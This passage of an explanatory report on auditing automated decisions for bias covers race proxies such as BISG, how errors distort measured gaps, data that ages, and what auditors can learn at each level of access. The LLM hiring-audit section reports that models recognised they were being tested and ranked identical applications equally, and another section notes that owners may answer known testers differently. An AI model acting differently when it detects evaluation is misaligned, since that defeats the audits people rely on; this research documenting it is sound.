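BISG also has trouble with surnames missing from the census table, because it can then use only the person's neighbourhood. Dasanaike and Imai found that 16% to 18% of Asian voters in Florida and North Carolina had unlisted surnames, compared with 6% to 11% of white voters. For Asian and Hispanic voters with unlisted surnames, BISG did barely better than a baseline classifier. Predictions improved when the researchers trained a model to recognise patterns in full names, so that it could use information from similar names when a surname was unlisted.

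Estimates also depend on how an auditor uses the probabilities. Chasalow and colleagues estimated the racial make-up of Florida's electorate in two ways. Assigning each voter to their single most likely race overstated the white share by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8. Keeping the probabilities is therefore better for a simple headcount, but measuring a gap in decisions is harder.

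### How misclassification shrinks a gap

Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 80% of group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. The auditor does not know applicants' groups, so she uses a proxy method to sort them into two groups. Group A members make up 80% of the first proxy group and 10% of the second.

The first proxy group's approval rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64%. The second's is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 80% = 78%. The auditor measures a gap of 14 points instead of the actual 20, because each proxy group includes some people who belong to the other group, which brings the two rates closer together.

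With two groups, the general rule is:

measured gap = true gap × (A's share of the first proxy group − A's share of the second)

Here that is 20 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 14. The shrinkage comes from assigning people to definite groups when their membership is uncertain. It does not come from a badly estimated model, since Chasalow and colleagues prove an equivalent result for an auditor who knows every probability exactly.

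In this case the error would change the result of the four-fifths test. The true impact ratio is 60/80, or 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold, but the measured ratio is 64/78, or 0.82, which is above it.

If the auditor knows how mixed the proxy groups are, dividing 14 by 0.7 gives 20 again. Measuring the mix requires a sample of similar applicants whose race is on record. Florida voters, whose race is on record, may not resemble people applying for car loans in Ohio.

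The same mixing occurs with several groups, but the results are harder to separate. Many audits use regression, a statistical method that compares groups while holding factors such as income constant. Xin and colleagues show that if the auditor enters estimated race into the regression as if it were true race, each group's result becomes a weighted mixture of several groups' results. The results tend to move towards the majority group's, which shrinks the measured gaps, even when the proxy's overall accuracy is high.

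### When the errors are related to the decisions

The calculation above assumes that the proxy's errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions, meaning that members of group A whom the proxy misclassifies are approved at the same rate as other members of A, and likewise for group B. This assumption is often false when the proxy uses addresses, because a neighbourhood's racial make-up is related to its residents' income, and income affects who gets a loan.

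*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two neighbourhoods of 100 applicants each. The richer one has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has the reverse. An auditor who knows only each applicant's neighbourhood can assign everyone in the richer one to A and everyone in the poorer one to B. The auditor can also weight by probability, counting each applicant in the richer neighbourhood as 0.7 of a person from A and 0.3 of a person from B.

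The table shows the gap in approval rates, in percentage points, under three lending policies. The first two are Chen and colleagues' examples, and the third is an added case with the same neighbourhoods.

| Lender's policy | True gap | Gap when assigning | Gap when weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the richer neighbourhood, 20% of A and 30% of B in the poorer one | 10 | 46 | 18 |
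| Approves 80% of A and 60% of B in both neighbourhoods | 20 | 8 | 3 |

Under the first policy, assigning people to groups greatly overstates the gap. The auditor counts 30 approved applicants from B as members of A, and 30 rejected applicants from A as members of B. Every error raises A's apparent approval rate or lowers B's.

Under the third policy, the errors are unrelated to the decisions, so assigning shrinks the gap as the rule predicts. Weighting shrinks it even more, hiding most of it, because the lender treats neighbours of different races unequally. Weighting gives the right answer only if race makes no difference among people with the same proxy information, as under the first policy. This is a serious weakness for an audit, because unequal treatment of otherwise similar people is one of the main things it should detect.

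Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include each applicant's race. They used only the racial make-up of the census tract as a proxy, since the public records have no surnames. Assigning people to groups overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them.

The overstatement depended on the probability the auditor required before assigning someone to a group. Raising that threshold from 50% to 90% increased both the overstatement and the share of applicants left out, which rose from 6.5% to 63%. Two auditors using the same data and proxy but different thresholds could therefore report different gaps.

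Tests with other data have also found errors in both directions. According to Xin and colleagues, two earlier mortgage studies found that BISG overstated disparities, while a study of loan approvals that used photographs to judge race found that BISG understated them. In their own data, which link North Carolina voters to car insurance premiums by ZIP code, the proxy's errors varied with local racial make-up and economic conditions. These errors remained correlated with the part of the premium the regression left unexplained, so the estimated disparity could be too small or too large.

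Old census data could add an error of the same kind. If richer white people move into a mostly Black neighbourhood, a BISG estimate based on old counts will overstate their probability of being Black. The lender may approve these newcomers more often than long-standing residents, which would raise the estimated approval rate for Black applicants and make the racial gap look smaller than it is.

A newer method, BIRDiE, tries to correct the bias by assuming that, among people of the same race in the same place, surname has no further connection with the outcome. If approvals in a neighbourhood fall as surnames become more typical of Black residents, the method can attribute the difference to race. This assumption is often more plausible than the one behind weighting, but married names can violate it. Dasanaike found that women who had taken the surname of a partner of another race differed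 politically from other women of their own race. As a result, BIRDiE overstated the gender gap in party support among Asian voters, nearly doubling it. A loan auditor would have to check whether these women also differ in income or credit history.

### Giving a range instead of one number

Each of these methods needs an assumption to produce a single estimate of disparity. Kallus and colleagues asked what can be learned from the data without one. In their setup, the auditor has one file with decisions, surnames and addresses, and another, usually from the census, with race, surnames and addresses. Neither file records both a person's race and the decision about them.

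Under the third policy in the table, the approval totals for each neighbourhood do not determine how many members of each group were approved. The richer neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the lender approves 74 of them. Between 44 and 70 of those approved must belong to A, because at most 30 can belong to B. In the poorer neighbourhood, the lender approves 66 applicants, of whom anywhere from 0 to 30 belong to A.

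Across both neighbourhoods, the lender approved between 44 and 100 of A's 100 members, and the rest of the 140 approvals went to B. A's approval rate could therefore be anywhere from 52 points lower than B's to 60 points higher. This range includes both the true gap of 20 points and a gap of zero.

For each combination of surname and place, the general limits are:

max(0, Pr(approved) + Pr(A) − 1) ≤ Pr(approved and A) ≤ min(Pr(approved), Pr(A))

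Adding up these limits over all the combinations gives the narrowest range that the data alone can justify. A larger sample makes the ends of the range more precise but does not bring them closer together. The range narrows when the proxies, surname and address, almost determine either a person's race or the decision. Under the first policy in the table, where everyone in a neighbourhood gets the same decision, the range shrinks to a single value, the correct 40 points.

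Kallus and colleagues tried the method on a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies for race. All the ranges contained the true gap, but they were wide and all included zero. Assuming that people with similar incomes have similar outcomes narrowed the income-based range only slightly. In a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race much better and the ranges were narrow.

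County and income are weaker proxies than surname and tract, so a BISG audit should usually give a narrower range than the mortgage test, but the range will often still be too wide to decide a legal case. The range is most useful when it excludes zero, because the auditor can then show that a gap exists without relying on a contested assumption. Other researchers have used the same approach to study tax audits.

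### What should an audit with incomplete data report?

Auditors often have protected attributes for only some people. Tomar examined what such an audit should disclose by simulating audits in which he hid race and sex labels from methods for repairing biased models. He used survey records from all 50 states and four prediction tasks: income, employment, public health coverage and moving house. Each audit involved choosing among an unmodified model and four repaired versions. In some runs he hid labels at random, and in others he hid them more often for people outside the largest group.

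The recommended repair changed in 20.1% of comparisons when 80% of the labels were available. It changed in 60.2% when no labels were available, more than the 53.8% when a complete audit was rerun. But two of the repairs depend on labels, so without any they produce the same model as no repair. When Tomar counted identical models as one, the 60.2% fell to 43.7%.

A repair that sets a separate decision threshold for each group gave another misleading result. In 94.2% of the cases where it reduced a gap by race or by sex, it also made things worse for some combination of the two, such as Black women. The repair had mostly made the model worse for everyone, rather than shifting harm to a small group. It lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points for both the whole population and the worst-served group. Rerunning the unmodified model also met the same test for harm 55% of the time.

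Tomar's proposed standard has nine items, each meant to prevent a misreading of this sort.

| What the audit should report | What it helps the reader judge |
|---|---|
| Every repair it could have recommended | Whether the result depends on the choice of candidates |
| The selection rule, accuracy tolerance and tie-breaker | Why one repair won |
| Which candidates make identical predictions | Whether a new recommendation means a different model |
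| How often the result changes in a rerun with complete labels | How much change is ordinary noise |
| How many people have labels and how many do not | How incomplete the data are |
| Whether labels are missing at random, and who lacks them | Whether some groups are harder to see |
| Gaps for combinations of race and sex | Whether an average hides harm to a smaller group |
| Accuracy for the worst-served group and for everyone | Whether a repair harms one group or all of them |
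| Which group is worst served, and how often that changes | Whether the harm has moved |

New York City's rule already requires some of this, including results for combined categories and the number of people whose category is unknown. Tomar knows of no existing standard that requires the check on identical models, the rerun with complete labels or a statement of which group is served worst. Reporting these items takes little extra work because the auditor already has the data. But he derived them from a single set of simulations and has not tested whether they help regulators or other readers.

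The standard covers missing labels but does not require details about estimated ones. An audit that uses BISG should also state which census year its tables come from, whether it assigned people to groups or weighted them, and the method's error rates for each group. If possible, it should report both its best estimate of the gap and the range of possible gaps that requires no assumption. Without this information, a reader who sees a 14-point gap cannot tell whether the true gap is 20 points, 10 points or zero.

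## What happens to an audit when its reference data ages or loses detail?

An audit needs data to compare its results with. If those data describe a population that has since changed, or have too few categories, records or columns, even an auditor who knows every applicant's race and sex can reach the wrong conclusion.

### Lost denominators

Suppose an employer hires 100 people, 20 of them women, from 1,000 qualified applicants. If 200 of the applicants were women, the employer hired 10% of the women and 10% of the men, so the impact ratio is 1. If 400 were women, it hired 5% of the women and 13.3% of the men, and the ratio is 0.375. The hires are 20% women in both cases, but the ratio changes because the denominators of the hiring rates, the numbers of women and men the employer could have hired, are different.

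When an auditor has to take the denominator for selection rates from labour-market statistics, even a small error can matter. Suppose women make up 20% of an employer's hires and 20% of the pool in the latest figures, but their share of the pool has since risen to 24%. The auditor calculates a ratio of women's to men's selection rates of 1, but the true ratio is 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. Old figures hide the exclusion of a group whose share of the pool is growing, and they make the employer look worse than it is if that share is shrinking.

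Surveys have a similar problem because statisticians weight the records to match population figures. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) used census survey records from 29 states to test whether regularly updating models that predict employment changed the gap in false-positive rates between Black and white people. When every record counted equally, updating appeared to narrow the gap by 0.69 percentage points. With the survey's weights, it widened the gap by 0.53 points, although the records and predictions were the same. This shows that population figures alone can reverse a finding, but it probably overstates the effect of an old census, because ignoring the weights is a cruder mistake than using outdated ones.

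### Merged categories

Suppose a lender approves 50% of applicants from one subgroup and 90% from another of the same size. If the data combine the two, their approval rate is 70%. If the lender also approves 70% of applicants from a third group, an audit would find no disparity between that group and the combined one. With separate records, the first subgroup's impact ratio is 50/90, or 0.56.

Merging subgroups also makes trends hard to interpret. If the first subgroup grows to three-quarters of the combined group, the combined approval rate falls to 60%, even though the lender treats each subgroup as before.

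Overall figures can also hide differences between racial groups in national health statistics. The US overdose death rate fell by 4% in 2023, but the rate among Black adults rose. The Federation of American Scientists points out that nearly all of the decline was among white adults.

Since 2018, mortgage applicants have been able to report a more specific Latino, Asian or Pacific Islander origin. Silver (2026), in *NCRC Analysis of the CFPB’s Section 1071 Rule of 2026*, writes that this detail revealed significant differences in access to credit within the broad categories. Silver works for the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, which campaigns for fair lending and opposed the CFPB's decision to drop such subgroups from its small-business lending rule. The CFPB argued that applicants would be reluctant to answer, but over 60% of eligible mortgage applicants reported a subgroup in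 2021.

Researchers often discard detail themselves. The popular COMPAS dataset of risk scores for criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, has six racial categories. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) could work out how 59 publications had handled these categories. Only one kept all six, 38 dropped the smaller groups, and 20 merged them, so more detailed data would not have helped most of these studies.

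### Smaller samples

Merging is tempting because results for small groups are imprecise. For two groups of *n* people with approval rates near *p*, the 95% margin of error on the gap is roughly:

1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If about 70% of applicants are approved, the 95% margin of error on the gap between two groups is about 4 percentage points with 1,000 people per group and 13 points with 100. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. A measured gap of 10 points would be strong evidence of a real difference in the larger sample but inconclusive in the smaller one.

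Small samples can also make gaps look bigger. Auditors often report a gap's size without its direction, so chance differences in opposite directions do not cancel out. If a lender approves two groups of 100 applicants at the same underlying rate of 70%, the measured gap will still average about 5 percentage points. Ceross and Zhu calculate an average gap of 2 points for groups of 500 and 2,000 people when both have a rate of 50%.

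Repeating the audit does not remove this error, but larger samples in each audit would reduce it. In one example, the original model has no gap and the updated model has a gap of 5 points. The audit overstates the original model's gap by about 2 points and subtracts it from the updated model's gap, so it finds an average increase of only 3 points. Averaging ten audits makes the estimate more consistent but no closer to the true 5 points.

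Records can also disappear unevenly. According to CFPB estimates that Silver cites, the 2026 small-business rule will cover lenders with about 63% of non-rural bank and credit union branches but only 25% of rural ones. The 2023 rule would have covered lenders with at least 65% of rural branches. Collecting more records from the lenders still covered would not show how the others treat their applicants.

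### Missing explanatory columns

Suppose two lenders each approve 70% of white-owned firms and 60% of Black-owned firms.

| | Lender 1, white-owned | Lender 1, Black-owned | Lender 2, white-owned | Lender 2, Black-owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants who are low-risk | 75% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Approval rate, low-risk | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Approval rate, high-risk | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
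| Overall approval rate | 70% | 60% | 70% | 60% |

Lender 1 treats firms with the same risk alike, so the difference in risk explains the whole gap. Lender 2 approves fewer Black-owned firms at both levels of risk. An auditor who sees only the bottom row cannot tell the lenders apart.

Loan prices and denial reasons, which the 2026 rule dropped, would give the auditor some evidence about risk. Lenders usually charge riskier borrowers more, and an investigator can check a denial reason such as weak cash flow. Neither would be conclusive, because the lender sets the price and writes the reason.

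Loan price is also an outcome that can differ between groups. If a lender approves 70% of applicants in each of two groups but charges one group 9% interest and the other 11%, a borrower in the second group pays about $2,000 more a year on a $100,000 loan. An auditor who had only the approval data would find no disparity. Silver reports that the CFPB acknowledged the value of price data for fair-lending analysis but considered them too complex and costly to collect.

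The rule does keep each firm's industry and years in business, so auditors can still compare firms that are similar in those respects.

### Frozen copies and continuing series

A frozen copy is a saved dataset that nobody updates, while a continuing series gains new records. The CDC's Social Vulnerability Index is back online, but it is now a frozen copy. Researchers can use a frozen copy to check old results or study the period it covers, but it describes the present less accurately as it ages.

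Some fairness measures are more sensitive to ageing data than others. Suppose a hiring tool passes 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, regardless of group. In the old data, half of each group is qualified, so the tool passes 50% of both. If the qualified share of one group later rises to 75%, the tool passes 65% of that group and still 50% of the other. The impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.77, although the tool's error rates have not changed.

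Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, prove a general version of this for the internal representations that models use to make predictions. If people with the same outcome still resemble those in the old data, equal error rates will continue to hold, but equal selection rates may not. Auditors who rely on impact ratios, which compare selection rates, therefore have particular reason to want recent data.

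### The Adult dataset

The best-known frozen copy of government data in fairness research is a dataset called Adult, or Census Income. Each record describes a person who answered the March 1994 Current Population Survey, a federal household survey (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022, *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*). Becker and Kohavi released the dataset in 1996 for testing machine-learning methods. The usual task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Fabris and colleagues surveyed fairness research from 2014 to mid-2021 and counted 118 uses of Adult, more than of any other dataset. They question whether it is a suitable general benchmark, partly because of its age and contrived task.

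The task is contrived because the $50,000 threshold does not correspond to anyone's decision. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* nevertheless treats an income above that threshold as a decision to advance a job applicant. In that paper's version of the data, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women are above the threshold, which gives an impact ratio of 0.36. That ratio describes what Americans earned in the 1990s, not how an employer chose between applicants.

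*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt a larger version of the Adult dataset from census sources and found that the choice of income threshold affects how unfair a model appears. It also proposed a replacement based on the American Community Survey. Researchers use this replacement through the Folktables software package, which has five prediction tasks: income, employment, public health coverage, moving house and commuting time. The 2018 income data alone cover more than 1.5 million adults, compared with fewer than 50,000 in Adult.

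Ding and colleagues used the new data to compare results across states and years. Measured fairness varied from state to state but stayed fairly stable between 2014 and 2018, even as the models' accuracy fell.

Comparing the new data with Adult is harder because inflation changes what the income task measures. An income of $50,000 in 2018 was worth about $30,000 in 1994 prices.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) tested the effect of geography more directly by training models on Californian data and testing them in 11 other states, where the share of white residents ranged from 68% to 95%. With two standard methods for limiting the difference in error rates between groups, the difference exceeded the chosen limit in all 11 states. A method designed to handle population changes came closest to the limit.

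On this evidence, applying a model in a different state is riskier than relying on data that are a few years old. But 2014 to 2018 was a calm period, and a recession or a pandemic could make data age much faster.

### Do researchers still use Adult?

Fairness researchers still use the Adult dataset, although its share seems to have fallen. Simson, Fabris and Kern found that Adult accounted for 30% of dataset uses in fairness papers up to 2021. In a smaller sample from 2023, its share was 20%, and Folktables already had 16%. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) found Adult in 48 of 95 studies of fairness in software, more than any other dataset. The search ran to September 2025 but included studies from several earlier years, so it does not show how common Adult was in 2025 alone.

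Papers from 2026 also use the Adult dataset. Ferrara tested his method for small groups on Adult and COMPAS, and Parikh and colleagues included Adult among five tabular benchmarks. In November, *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) called Adult "arguably the most studied benchmark dataset" in machine learning. That paper needed data with more than two possible outcomes and found few real datasets that had them, so it sorted the people in Adult into three classes by income and education. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) ran its main tests on American Community Survey records and used Adult only as one of several additional checks.

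An old dataset is useful for comparing methods because everyone can test on the same records. But the best method on Adult may not be the best elsewhere. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, tested seven methods for reducing bias on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. No method was consistently best, and the rankings varied considerably. Their collection of 44 datasets, FairGround, makes broader tests easier, but large datasets are still hard to use. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) used 36 of the 44, including Adult and small versions of the Folktables tasks, but left out the full Folktables and HMDA data because of their size.

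Researchers also keep using old data from the replacement. *ShapShift* (2026) relies on Folktables data from 2014 to 2018, and *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) uses the 2018 income task alongside Adult. They use old data out of habit, since the government has kept running both underlying surveys. Ceross and Zhu, for example, used American Community Survey records up to 2024. The 2025 records are not yet available because the Census Bureau has delayed their release.

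## What can auditors find at each level of access to a deployed system?

An audit needs both data about people and evidence of what the system does to them. Outsiders may have access to anything from a page of summary figures to the model itself.

| Access | What it can show | What it cannot show | Does it need government data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results | The rates the owner reports | Whether other measures look worse | Only to judge whether the applicants were typical |
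| Black-box queries | How the system responds to chosen inputs | How many real people it affects | Not for matched tests; often for estimating the wider effect |
| Data donated by users | What happened to the donors | Whether the donors are typical | Helpful for weighting the donors |
| Records obtained by request | Real decisions, sometimes with outcomes | The formula, and anything nobody recorded | The records are government data, usually state or local |
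| Internal records with outcome labels | Error rates, calibration and sometimes the cause of a gap | Whether the system behaves the same way elsewhere | Usually not, if the owner records race and sex |
| The model and its training data | What the developer trained it to predict, and how it processes inputs | What happened to real people, unless decision records come with it | Sometimes, to check whom the training data leave out |

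*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies access by what investigators can obtain rather than who they are, since the same party may get more in one case than in another. Deeper technical access does not always bring more useful evidence. Anyone who holds a model can also query it, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats logs, documentation and training data as a separate kind of access. Without the logs, an auditor could have all of a hiring model's parameters and still not know which applicants it rejected.

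### Published results

New York City's hiring rule requires employers to post selection rates and impact ratios for each group. A reader can use the group sizes to check whether chance could explain a gap, but cannot calculate a measure that the posted summary leaves out.

Audits of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, can reach different conclusions about racial disparity depending on the measure they use. Its developer, Northpointe, published a study of how often, in a pair of defendants, the tool gave the higher score to the one who went on to reoffend. The rate was 69% for white defendants and 67% for Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), by the news organisation ProPublica, repeated the test on its own data and reported 62.5% and 62.3%. Both studies found that the tool ranked defendants about equally well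 in the two groups. This measure doesn't show which group suffers more from the tool's mistakes, and ProPublica found a large difference between the groups in those mistakes.

Published evidence can also be scarce. ProPublica cites a 2013 review of 19 risk-assessment methods. The review found that most had only one or two US studies of their validity, often by the tool's developers. One of the reviewers told ProPublica that she had found no substantial set of US studies on whether the scores were racially biased.

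### Black-box queries and Gender Shades

With black-box access, auditors can choose what to test. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. It used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, each labelled by sex and skin type. Each product misclassified less than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

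All three companies released new versions. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji retested them for a 2019 paper, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of these women. This suggests that public criticism, not just general progress in the technology, pushed the named companies to act. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as evidence that public audits can prompt improvements.

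*Gender Shades* needed no government statistics because the researchers chose and labelled the faces themselves. But they could not learn why the software failed by querying it, and they could not infer from its error rates on parliamentarians' faces how many people a customer's camera misclassified.

Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Auditors can repeat a query thousands of times, which they could hardly do with a human decision-maker, and the same approach works on any kind of model. They can also look for problems before the system has harmed anyone. However, a system's owner may answer known testers differently from ordinary users, so Cen and Alur go too far in saying that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice.

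### Language models and invented applicants

Economists have long tested employers by sending them matching applications under names that suggest different races. Researchers now do the same with language models, but the results conflict. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lists some studies that found models favoured women and minorities and others that found they penalised minority applicants, although they all showed the model one application at a time.

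One proposed explanation is the format of the question. An earlier test on requests for charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. In each field, they combined each of 12 profiles that did not reveal race or sex with 40 pairs of names. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model rated the profiles from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions on them, and ranked them in groups of four.

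The researchers planned 36 comparisons between groups. At the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. No difference was significant after the correction. In hiring, models shortlisted about 56% of applicants. The rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points lower than for white names, a difference within the margin of error. The impact ratio was above 0.99.

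The largest effect Vohra and Ravikiran measured came from list order. Among four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 of a rank on average. This effect was 0.094 in standardised units, compared with 0.049 for the largest racial or gender difference in the rankings. The two estimates are imprecise enough that list order may not matter more than the candidate's name.

A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting artificial gaps in the triage rankings. They recovered a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. The results are therefore good evidence against a large bias in these conditions, but weak evidence against a small one. For hiring, further requests narrowed the uncertainty enough to rule out a ranking penalty against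 Black names as large as the biggest one in the charitable-aid study, but they could not rule out a penalty of that size for lending or triage.

The models often detected that they were being tested. When the researchers showed them a set of identical applications under different names and asked what the request was for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. The models also ranked identical applications equally every time. These ties are not proof of a hidden preference, because the models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby. But the researchers learned nothing about rankings from the most obvious test, changing only the name, so they had to disguise the comparison by mixing applicants of varying quality.

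One of their own checks initially gave a misleading result because the schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. Rewording the question seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points, but comparing ratings of the same applications reduced the effect to almost nothing. Invented applicants give an auditor control over the comparison only if every group gets the same applications.

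Alexander and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result. They found 506 everyday scenarios in which a language model's choices differed by race, gender identity or political ideology. For example, in scenarios that offered a formal and an informal way to communicate, the model chose the formal one 40% of the time when playing Native American or Pacific Islander characters and 57% when playing white, Black or Asian ones.

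In these audits, Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to judge applicants, whereas Alexander and colleagues asked a model to act as a member of each group. Alexander and colleagues also searched deliberately for differences, making up to three more attempts when a scenario showed none. If there were no real differences and each attempt had a 5% chance of a false alarm, four attempts would produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. The researchers started from 804 combinations of activity and characteristic, so chance alone is unlikely to explain most of the 506 cases. But Alexander and colleagues say that the number does not measure how often such bias occurs in ordinary use.

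### From the model to the employer's use of it

A test of a language model measures how that model responds to certain prompts. Employers can learn about a risk from such a test, and researchers can use it to compare models under the same conditions, but it cannot establish whether a particular employer discriminates. Vohra and Ravikiran state that their results do not certify any deployed system as fair or unfair.

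An employer using a model writes its instructions, chooses which parts of a résumé to include, decides the order in which applicants are listed, sets the cut-off for an interview and decides whether a person reviews the result. Suppose an employer lists applicants in order of arrival, and men tend to apply earlier. A model that favours applicants listed first will then favour men, even if it ignores sex completely. A test that shuffles the order will miss this effect because shuffling averages it out.

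Deployers can also choose the wrong version of a tool. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high-risk reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County, Florida, did not use it. An auditor who tested the software only in isolation could have found that the women's version worked well without learning that the county used a different one.

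The evidence may also be split between two companies. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a business that uses another company's model typically has the prompts and logs, but not the training data or the model's weights (the numbers set during training). The developer has those, but may not know whom an employer using the model interviewed or how those people performed. A full audit may therefore need both companies to cooperate.

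### Data donated by users

People who have used a system or been assessed by it can share their results with researchers. Job applicants, for example, might share the résumés they submitted, the scores they received and whether they got an interview. This gives researchers evidence about the tool the employer actually uses, without the employer's help. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that users and outside researchers often see behaviour that controlled tests miss.

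Donors can also report their own race and sex, which avoids the need for a proxy method. The main problem is that the people who volunteer may not represent everyone the tool assessed. Suppose a tool passes half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women. If 20% of the rejected women donate their data but only 10% of everyone else does, the donors will include 50 successful and 100 unsuccessful women, and 50 successful and 50 unsuccessful men. The pass rate among donors is then 33% for women and 50% for men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.67 when the true ratio is 1.

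Government statistics can help researchers weight donors so that they resemble the population in age, race or region. This weighting would not correct the error in this example, because the donors differ from other applicants in the outcome itself. Researchers can reduce the problem by recruiting people before they learn the tool's decision.

Users can report problems that no researcher thought to test, but they may also overlook bias that matches their own expectations. Alexander and colleagues showed 500 people pairs of scenarios and asked which scenario in each pair was more in need of review. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that the model made women seem too fearful, while another found the behaviour realistic. Donated records are probably more useful than complaints alone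 because researchers can look for gaps that the donors did not notice.

### Records obtained by request: COMPAS

When a public agency uses a system, open-records laws may let outsiders obtain the system's decisions. ProPublica chose Broward County partly because Florida's open-records laws are strong. The sheriff's office supplied COMPAS scores for all 18,610 people it had scored in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial, and used names and dates of birth to match them to about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website. In a check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

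The sheriff's records included race, and ProPublica used later arrests as outcome labels. With these data, it could calculate error rates for 7,214 people. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would commit a new offence within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
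| Reoffended, but had a low score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a medium or high score and reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe defended it using other measures. Both could make a case because, as the last row shows, a medium or high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either race. The dispute led directly to research on this conflict between calibration and equal error rates. US courts were still using Northpointe's tool in 2025.

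The study also produced a public dataset that others could check and reuse. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used it to test how COMPAS treated Hispanic defendants. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in it. ProPublica had correctly dropped people who had not reoffended if it could not follow them for two years, but it kept reoffenders whom the county had scored too recently for a full two-year follow-up. The dataset therefore contains too many reoffenders, which raises the percentages in the last row of the table. The mistake cannot affect ProPublica's best-known finding, which is in the first row, because that row counts only people who did not reoffend.

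The records could not show how COMPAS produced its scores. According to ProPublica's article *Machine Bias*, the tool used 137 questions, none about race. Northpointe disclosed some of the factors, such as education and employment, but withheld the calculations as proprietary. ProPublica could still test whether race predicted the scores. Among defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and later offending, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score.

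The outcome label is also imperfect because it records arrests rather than crimes, and police may watch some groups more closely than others. If they arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, the records will overstate how often Black defendants reoffend, and the scores will look more accurate for those defendants than the scores really are.

All the data came from state and local government, so the federal changes since 2025 would not have prevented this study. But a records request would not have worked on a private employer.

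### Internal records: the health-cost algorithm

A system owner's internal records can answer more questions because they connect the system's inputs and decisions to what happened afterwards. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used these records to study software that helps US health systems choose patients for extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimated that such tools covered about 200 million people a year.

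The researchers worked with a large academic hospital to obtain data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Patients had reported their own race to the hospital. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically selected those in the top 3% for the programme. Doctors considered the rest of the top 45% for enrolment.

The team first compared patients with the same score and found that Black patients were sicker on average. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected, Black patients' share of automatic selections would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

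To find out why, the researchers looked at what the software predicted. It did not use race, but they knew that its developer had trained it to predict patients' medical costs in the following year. The algorithm worked by that standard, since Black and white patients with the same score had almost the same actual costs. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and white patients had costs of $4,995.

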